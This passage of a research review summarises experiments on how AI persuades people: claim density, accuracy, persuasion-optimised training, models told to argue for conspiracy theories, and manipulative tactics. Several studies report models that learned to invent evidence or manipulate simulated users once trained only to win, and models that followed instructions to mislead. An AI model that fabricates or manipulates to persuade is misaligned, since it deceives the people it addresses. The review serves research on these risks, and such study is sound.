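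The researchers then compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. A group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89). The link was just as strong among the human groups alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. But the experiment limited speed and length and did not directly limit the number of claims. With only 13 groups, anything else that rises along with claims could produce a similar pattern.

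If persuasion depends on the number of claims, coaching could have achieved only a little, by a rough calculation that does not come from the study. Assuming each doubling of claims adds the same amount, going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and adds 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, so their effect should have risen by 4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37/12), or about 1.6 pp. The measured gain was 1.0 pp, with an interval that includes 1.6. To match the AI's 37 claims, the debaters would have had to double their number of claims three more times.

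The number of claims doesn't seem to fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made between four and five, so by the same arithmetic the AI should have been ahead by roughly 3.6 pp. But they tied, and the interval for the AI's lead excludes a difference that large. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims. An AI that usually writes 300 words may also be bad at writing 50, in which case some of the 4.2 pp it lost had nothing to do with the number of claims.

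### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may persuade the recipient a little. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the recipient. Or recipients may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are.

Someone who is persuaded by one good argument out of 37 is responding to a reason. But if people use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging whether a claim is right, then giving them many arguments comes close to manipulation, as when the charity chatbot sends a donor forty claims at once.

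A little evidence suggests that the AI did not persuade people simply by overwhelming them. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, so if it had, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. At the follow-up months later, at least as large a share of the AI's effect remained as of the human persuaders' effect, but both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is imprecise.

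*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an AI then argued against it. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the AI conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
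| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. It still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

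The brief version's result is harder to explain by claim density. That version made about a third fewer claims than the standard one, yet belief fell by at least as much. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. But their experiment is a weak test of this, because it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. At 2.6 points per doubling, cutting the claims by a third would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points.

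The two findings may also be compatible. Someone who has just explained why they think the moon landing was fake has told the AI which facts to look for, so a few may be enough to persuade them. When a person has only a vague opinion about a policy, the AI has much less information to use and may need to try many claims before one matters to them.

The persuasiveness of AI arguments doesn't seem to depend on people trusting machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that the AI was a human expert, and it reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as when they called it an AI. A good argument drafted with AI should therefore keep most of its persuasiveness when a person sends it.

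### Do recipients notice false claims?

Factual claims seem to be essential to persuasion, but they may not have to be true. In the comparison of 13 groups, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75, against 0.89). If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But the two counts rise and fall together, so this gap is modest evidence by itself.

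More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with recipients' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Each accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in the other. Recipients also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Errors in the automated fact-checking would make any real correlation look weaker. But in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a similar system's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84), so such errors probably don't explain why the correlation was so close to zero. More likely, people couldn't tell which statements were inaccurate. For example, someone who doesn't know how many people claim a certain benefit won't notice that the number they're given is wrong.

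Truth may still give persuaders some advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for something true and 71% when arguing for something false. Human persuaders succeeded 59% and 34% of the time, respectively. So people can resist false conclusions to some extent, even if they rarely spot the individual false claims that support them.

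### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to make an AI more persuasive and measured how each affected accuracy. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

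The researchers tested two ways of training AI to persuade. In one, a model learned to imitate 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. In the other, they used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

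| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 pp | Higher, when later training was the same |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model picks each reply (open-source models) | +2.3 pp | 2.2 points lower |
| Imitating successful conversations (open-source models) | +0.3 pp, not significant | 4.9 points higher |
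| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | 12.5 points lower |

Personal information about the recipient added only 0.4 pp, in line with the other experiments on tailoring. The reward model added about 0.6 pp for commercial models, much less than for open-source ones. But it made an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people don't necessarily need a large company's permission to use a persuasive AI.

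Telling the AI to use facts is the change an ordinary user could most easily copy. It raised the AI's effect to 10.6 percentage points, from 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the recipient's moral values or to rely on sympathetic listening made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

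One plausible reason is that a model has learned only a limited number of relevant facts well. If it is asked for 25 claims instead of 10, it has to use some it has learned badly or make some up.

Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 pp more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the slowed-down AI's persuasion by 7.5 pp, but the drop was 4.2 pp, so each extra claim probably adds less as the number of claims grows. Newer models are already making more claims. With the same instructions and some of the same issues, the chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the earlier average.

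#### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive options. It would move recipients by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A recipient would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims instead of five, and about seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

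A commentary from Science Media Centre Spain points out that the study shows inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power, not that inaccurate information is more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive, and a version they told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

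If so, persuasion and accuracy don't have to conflict. When the researchers gave models the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A person who uses AI to persuade can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing an accurate model, but can't judge a model's accuracy by how persuasive it is.

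### Training an AI only to win

A company could go further than picking the best of 12 replies and train its writing tool on the messages that sell the most. Suppose a charity's tool learns only from which letters bring in donations. If a letter with an invented deadline raises more money, it counts as a success, and the training doesn't penalize the false deadline.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried this with two small open-source models, Qwen and Llama. The researchers told each model to stay truthful and had it write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people who chose between the two messages in each pair. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages and, in the method shown below, on the audience's comments. Another AI model judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained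 disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

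Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. But most of the increases were small, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%.

The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

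In one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable stand-in for real people when judging sales pitches, but it doesn't show whether people liked the pitches because of the false details.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger change. Their models played prosecutors in real criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to persuade a juror, played by another AI model, to convict. Training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting.

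Before training, the models invented about one piece of evidence per case when facing a juror who began with only a 10% belief in guilt. After training, they invented more than six, though nobody had told them to mislead. They also invented more on two tasks they hadn't trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

Some of this may not have been deception in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabrications and asked whether they were true, the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to say yes. Training seems to have made the models worse at recognising fabrications as well as more inclined to produce them. However, when the researchers trained another version to detect fabrications almost perfectly, it still used about as many deceptive and coercive tactics as before.

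Other simulations have produced similar results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among AI agents that bargained for money. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. Its results suggest that even if only a very small fraction of users reward manipulation, a model may learn to manipulate those users in particular.

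Training a tool only for persuasion can make it less truthful even when no one instructs it to lie, at least in simulations. The best evidence from real people shows a smaller effect. The reward model in the UK study, which was trained on the opinions of human recipients, lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. Perhaps people reward fabrication less than an AI juror does. The reward model also only chose among replies that the persuading AI would have written anyway, whereas the prosecutors' training changed the models themselves. Full training on human reactions might therefore lower accuracy more.

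### Could people end up better informed?

Persuasion that depends on information has the advantage that people may learn something. The conspiracy experiments are the clearest example. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing a conspiracy theory leaned against it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked to the AI about something unrelated. The AI was just as effective when it was told only to inform people as when it was told to persuade them.

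Those conversations started from beliefs that were mostly false, so the AI could persuade people by giving them accurate information. On a question such as how high a tax should be, an AI can state only true facts and still be one-sided. The AI may also have more information about one side, which Vargiu and Nai suggest caused the uneven errors in the election experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that whether AI leaves people better informed depends on what it replaces. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a conversation in which 84% of claims are accurate could easily inform people better than a leaflet. The effect of the most persuasive combination in the UK study is harder to judge. People would receive roughly 11 more accurate claims than usual and six more inaccurate ones, and whether they ended up better informed would depend on which ones they remembered.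 They might also receive so many claims that they couldn't tell which were important.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in false stories but did not give them a lasting ability to spot such stories on their own.

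## Do language models persuade as well when told to mislead?

When people are unsure about a question, language models persuade them about as well with misleading arguments as with truthful ones. Truthful arguments work better when people are already confident in the right answer. Telling a model to use manipulative tactics, instead of just giving it a goal, has made little consistent difference.

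In these studies, researchers wrote the instructions and the AI held the conversation, so nobody measured whether a person became better at misleading others. The results are most useful for estimating what a dishonest person could achieve by giving an AI competent instructions and letting it do the talking.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that planes spray chemicals to control people. Their belief in the theory started between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for its side.

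The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when the AI argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The safeguards made almost no difference, since the ordinary model argued for the conspiracy 97% of the time, as often as the altered one.

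An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so the experiments mostly compare misleading people with informing them. On average, neither had a clear advantage.

In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The averages don't show this difference. The AI made many people a little more inclined to believe a theory, but it was better at getting people to abandon one. A manipulator who needs the recipient to be certain may therefore do worse than the averages suggest.

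Participants also thought slightly better of the AI that misled them. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

#### Corrections

After the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

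This is encouraging, but the conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from an AI that had access to every false claim and the instructions behind them. Someone deceived outside a study might wait months for a correction, or never get one.

The deception may also have had an effect that outlasted the correction. People who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below their starting belief in the theory, while those who heard only the case against it ended 12.1 points below theirs. This comparison is only suggestive, because the correction addressed particular false claims and not the whole theory.

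#### Telling the model to use only the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments now raised belief by only 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), while its arguments against the conspiracies worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

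The weaker effect had two causes. In 14.8% of the conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than when it could lie.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each reason contributed. The conversations in which the AI did as it was told must have raised belief by about (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852, or 7.8 points, for the overall average to be 4.55. So weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the total drop of about 7, from 11.9 to 4.6, and the AI's failure to argue for the theory accounts for about 3.

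The researchers recruited these participants separately, and they were about ten years younger on average than those in the second experiment. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the case against the theories worked equally well in both groups, and age did not predict how easily people changed their minds.

The AI could still mislead people with true statements, so a manipulator may not need one that lies. In an invented example, it might say that governments have seeded clouds and once ran secret experiments on the public, and let the reader connect those facts to the trails behind planes. The charity used the same technique in its selectively true letter. Even when the AI was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average conversation.

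#### Four newer models

The fourth experiment used four of the most capable models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. Three of them mostly followed their instructions.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
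| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Which side had the advantage depended on the model. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most, which again suggests that false claims were not what made the arguments persuasive. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini complied with its instructions somewhat less often than the others.

All three newer models persuaded people more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote about twice as many words per conversation as ordinary GPT-4o, so they may have been more persuasive because they supplied more apparent facts, as in the contests with human debaters.

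The fourth model, GPT-5.2, complied in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the conspiracy in 63% and refused outright in 16%. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

#### What people would tell others

Before and after these conversations, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The AI that argued against the theories reduced the share of people who would publicly support their theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would publicly oppose it by 22.2.

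The AI that argued for the theories had much less effect. Support rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude and by 8.5 with Grok, but both changes narrowly missed statistical significance. Support did not clearly change after conversations with Gemini. Yet all three models had changed private beliefs substantially.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything, so the evidence is only what people said they would do. If people do behave this way, it is more reassuring about rumours than about scams, because a rumour spreads only if people repeat it, while a scam works if one person privately believes it and pays.

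### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

The conspiracy experiments compared false conclusions with true ones. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation differently, by keeping the goal the same and changing the methods. They used Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

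- an AI with a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics
- an AI with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation
- a set of information cards that favoured one side, with no AI

The second condition is close to plain advocacy, except that participants didn't know the AI had a side, which some philosophers would call manipulative in itself.

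The researchers measured two kinds of change in belief. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved closer to the AI's position, and as "flipped" if someone switched to that position from the opposing one. They also measured whether people would take a step such as signing a petition, and whether they would commit part of a small bonus payment.

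| Domain | AI compared with cards | Manipulative tactics compared with hidden goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Better at strengthening and flipping beliefs and at getting petitions signed, but not at raising donations | No clear difference |
| Finance | Better at strengthening and flipping beliefs and at getting people to invest their bonus, but not at getting them to consult an adviser | Better at strengthening beliefs |
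| Health | With tactics, better at flipping preferences; with a hidden goal alone, worse at strengthening them | Better at flipping preferences |

Explicit manipulation therefore clearly outperformed near-plain advocacy on only two of twelve outcomes, one in finance and one in health. Most of the effect in these experiments was available without manipulative tactics, which suggests that an AI willing to use them may not be much more useful to a dishonest persuader than one that only argues a case.

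The AI did worst in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. The researchers presented these cards as reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions or search results used in the other domains. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. So the AI's weak result in health may be due as much to the cards and the safeguards as to people's resistance to manipulation.

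Indian participants also differed from British and American ones on almost every measure. In health and public policy, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. The countries would therefore have ranked differently in a study that measured only beliefs than in one that measured only actions.

#### Why frequent manipulation wasn't more effective

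In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues when the researchers asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Asking for the cues more than tripled the share of messages that contained them, but it produced no clear gain on any outcome.

One likely reason is that some tactics backfire. Conversations were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour when the AI appealed to guilt or fear, but more likely to change beliefs when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. When an AI uses all of these tactics, their effects may partly offset each other. These are only correlations, though, and the AI may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

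Another reason is that both versions mostly used ordinary argument. About 70% of messages contained no manipulative cue even when the researchers had asked for manipulation. If people are persuaded mostly by facts and reasons, adding a guilt trip to every third message may not change much, and it could take up space the AI would otherwise have used for an argument.

Both versions could also use selective truth, which the count of cues doesn't include. The 8.8% figure may therefore understate how manipulative the version without explicit tactics was, which would make comparing the two versions less informative.

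#### An adviser with a hidden agenda

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that adding tactics to a hidden goal made little difference. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o and rated them again.

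One version of the AI tried to help people. A second secretly tried to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version, and in 28% or 36% with the helpful version (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, they switched in 42% of cases with either manipulative version and in 13% with the helpful one.

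The large gap between the helpful and manipulative versions shows that an AI can lead people to a bad choice. It doesn't show that manipulation works better than honest persuasion, because the helpful version wasn't trying to persuade people to choose a particular option. The comparison between the two manipulative versions is more relevant here, and it showed no benefit from the list of tactics. But with only about 39 people per group, each making three decisions, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

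The tactics may have made people more suspicious. In the purchasing decisions, 29% of people whose AI had the list of tactics said, unprompted, that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only a hidden goal. Most people still called both versions helpful. A manipulator may do better with an AI that simply gives biased advice, since obvious tactics can make people wary.

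### True and false answers, with people as a comparison

None of the experiments so far had human persuaders, so they can't show how much a dishonest person would gain by delegating to AI, or whether an honest one would gain as much. Two studies that used questions with right and wrong answers come closer to showing this.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person whose pay depended on persuading them. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

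People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right. Claude raised accuracy from that level by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive. This is a fairer comparison than how often quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing, which was 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. Because people already got most questions right on their own, a persuader who did nothing would have seemed far more successful on that measure when assigned the truth.

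In the other study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and was right half the time. The table shows the results of both studies.

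| Measure | Persuader | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in quiz accuracy, in points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| | Paid person | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Share of people who adopted the adviser's answer | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| | Another participant | 65% | 33% |

In the second study, human advisers did much better when arguing for the truth, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5's difference was smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.06). But a direct comparison found that the gap between the two differences could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that truth matters less to an AI's success than to a person's.

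In both studies, handing the conversation to an AI would have helped a liar more than an honest persuader. In the quiz, Claude outperformed people by 4.4 points when arguing for the truth and by 7.3 when arguing for a falsehood. In the second study, GPT-5's lead was 13 percentage points for the truth and 30 for falsehoods.

This is the closest these studies come to the comparison of honest and manipulative uplift set out at the start, and it is suggestive at best. In the quiz, Claude's two leads differ by 2.9 points, and a rough calculation from the spread of scores gives an interval from about −3 to 8. Liu and colleagues also point out that truthful persuaders had less room to make a difference because 70% of answers were already right. On their other measure, how often people chose the answer the persuader was pushing, Claude led by 3.5 points when truthful and 10.3 when misleading. That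 gap is harder to attribute to chance, but truthful persuaders had less room to make a difference here too.

Liars could plausibly gain more from AI help than honest persuaders. Human advisers in the second study did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had earlier rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the false answer. People may find it hard to build a good case for something they think is wrong, or may feel uncomfortable trying. An AI can write a fluent case for either side, so it would remove a handicap that honest persuaders don't have.

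### What recipients already know

The studies have conflicting results on whether language models persuade better when arguing for the truth, and much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how much recipients already knew. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this by pooling conversations from its four experiments. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI did about equally well arguing for true and false answers. Among those who were 90% confident, it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for true answers.

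Almost all of that advantage came from people who were confident and right, who became hard to talk out of their answer. People who were confident and wrong were nearly as easy to persuade as those who were unsure. Someone who knows why an answer is right can check the AI's argument against that knowledge.

This fits the conspiracy experiments, which included only people who were unsure and found no consistent advantage for truth. Because they left out firm sceptics, those experiments can't show how well an AI would convert one. A manipulator can often choose the target or the subject, and would presumably choose a subject the target knows little about.

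The advantage also seemed to require a conversation. When the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, people with strong views accepted true and false answers about equally often. Discussion may expose the weaknesses in a false argument, at least to people who know enough to look for them.

### Misleading the same person repeatedly

In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than people but lost about one point with each question. Its success fell significantly over time when it argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones. Human persuaders showed no decline in either case. Claude's decline may matter more to a manipulator who needs someone's trust for weeks than to one who needs it once.

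People who had stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its later suggestions less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. They seem to have concluded that it was unreliable.

An earlier experiment in the study with GPT-5 as an adviser found no such learning when participants weren't told which answers were correct. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people on the fifth question, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. When the researchers told people the correct answer after each question, the figures were 61% and 95%.

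The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to watch for errors, and they had ten questions instead of five. In the adviser study, the last question was also the one each person had felt least sure about, so they had little choice but to rely on the AI. Outside a laboratory, people rarely learn straight away that advice was wrong, and someone who believes a lie may never find out.

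Even people who noticed the errors were unsure whether they were deliberate. Those who received feedback on an AI that was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. A manipulator whose AI is caught misleading people may therefore still be able to blame a malfunction.

### Stakes and models

Having a small amount of money at stake does not seem to protect people from being misled. The quiz takers lost pay for wrong answers, and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI got more people to invest a real bonus, or what they believed was one. The sums were at most a few dollars, though. Someone about to transfer their savings might check the facts or ask a relative, but participants in these studies had neither the time nor the reason to do so.

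Differences between models may matter more. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three adviser experiments, sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer, particularly if the participant argued back. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, though the researchers had also dropped some of the questions that were hardest to defend. Truth's overall advantage across all four experiments narrowly missed statistical significance when conversations in which a model conceded were excluded. Some of that advantage may therefore have come from older models failing to follow instructions, and models that follow them more reliably would be more useful to someone who wants to mislead people.

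Newer models don't have to develop that way, as the conspiracy experiment shows. GPT-5.2, which came from the same company as GPT-5, mostly refused to promote a conspiracy theory. But its refusals don't show that it would turn down every request to mislead. It may have been more willing to defend a wrong answer to a physics puzzle, which is a much less obvious kind of harm.

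## Does AI help people deceive and manipulate others?

AI probably helps people deceive others, mainly by making deception cheaper and easier, but there is no good evidence that it helps deceivers more than honest persuaders. No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly by giving people AI help and randomly assigning some to persuade honestly and others to manipulate.

Such an experiment would be feasible, since researchers already run similar trials for other dangerous skills. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges in a randomised trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a similar trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed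 the series, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. Language models do well on written biology tests, so this result suggests that we shouldn't infer how much an AI helps people from what it can do alone.

The quiz study in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* was close to the missing experiment. The researchers randomly assigned paid human persuaders to argue for right or wrong answers, but they banned participants from using AI. If they had given half of the human persuaders an AI assistant, the study would have had all four conditions.

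The existing evidence is about deception, so it doesn't show whether AI makes people better at manipulation that involves no lie, such as guilt trips or emotional blackmail.

### Promises people may not keep

The nearest substitute is a trust game that 1,082 people played in pairs for real money in *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023). The first player could either take a guaranteed £1.25 for each of them or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could keep £3.50 and leave the first with nothing, or accept £2.50 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of £3. A first player who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether they had been unlucky or their partner had been dishonest.

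Some second players could send a message beforehand. Others could write their own message or pick one of five ChatGPT-written promises to roll the die. A control group couldn't communicate. The game gave players a reason to promise to roll and then keep the money, though the researchers didn't tell anyone to deceive.

| | Own messages only | ChatGPT promises also available |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to roll and did | 44% | 64% |
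| Promised to roll but kept the money | 12% | 18% |
| Partners who trusted after a promise | 62% | 57% |

The first two rows combine the reported rates of making and keeping promises. Kept promises rose by about 20 percentage points and broken promises by about 6, although a rough interval for the increase in broken promises runs from −1 to 13. In relative terms, both rose by roughly half. ChatGPT seems to have made it easier for both honest and dishonest players to make promises, but it didn't make their promises more believable.

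In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, players who chose a promise written by ChatGPT kept it 78% of the time, and players who chose to write their own kept it 79% of the time. The researchers had expected untrustworthy players to let ChatGPT write their promises so that they would feel less guilty, but that didn't happen.

More troublingly, only one player sent an honest warning when the ChatGPT promises were available. When players could only write their own messages, 15% of the messages advised the partner to take the safe money. This was good advice, since most of the players who gave it kept the £3.50. All five ready-made messages were promises, and seeing them may have led people to promise when they would otherwise have been frank.

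This is a very limited kind of drafting help, because the researchers chose the promises themselves and a promise of a few sentences leaves little room for skill. Recipients also knew that their partner might be using ChatGPT. *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (Dempsey, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, tested AI that edited players' own messages for tone and clarity in trust games. Payoffs fell, except when the original messages were in poor English. Perhaps good editing makes everyone sound equally sincere, so partners can't tell whom to trust, but lower payoffs alone don't establish that.

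### Making a lie sound true

AI can also reword a lie that someone has already written. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, software that sorts text into categories, to tell whether short stories about events in people's lives were true or invented. It was right 78% of the time.

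People and the language model Llama 3.3 then tried to reverse the classifier's verdict by rewriting a story without changing its meaning. They had up to ten attempts and received the verdict after each one.

| Task | Success by people | Success by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The model was also quicker with lies. It reached its best version after 2.4 attempts on average, while people needed 4.2.

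People adjusted their wording to suit the task. For example, they used fewer words about thinking when they wanted a lie to look true, and more when they wanted a truth to look false. The model used fewer in both cases. It seems to have rewritten statements the same way whatever the goal, and the result happened to look truthful to the classifier. So people understood better how lies sound, but the model would be more useful to a liar, because liars rarely need to make a truth look false.

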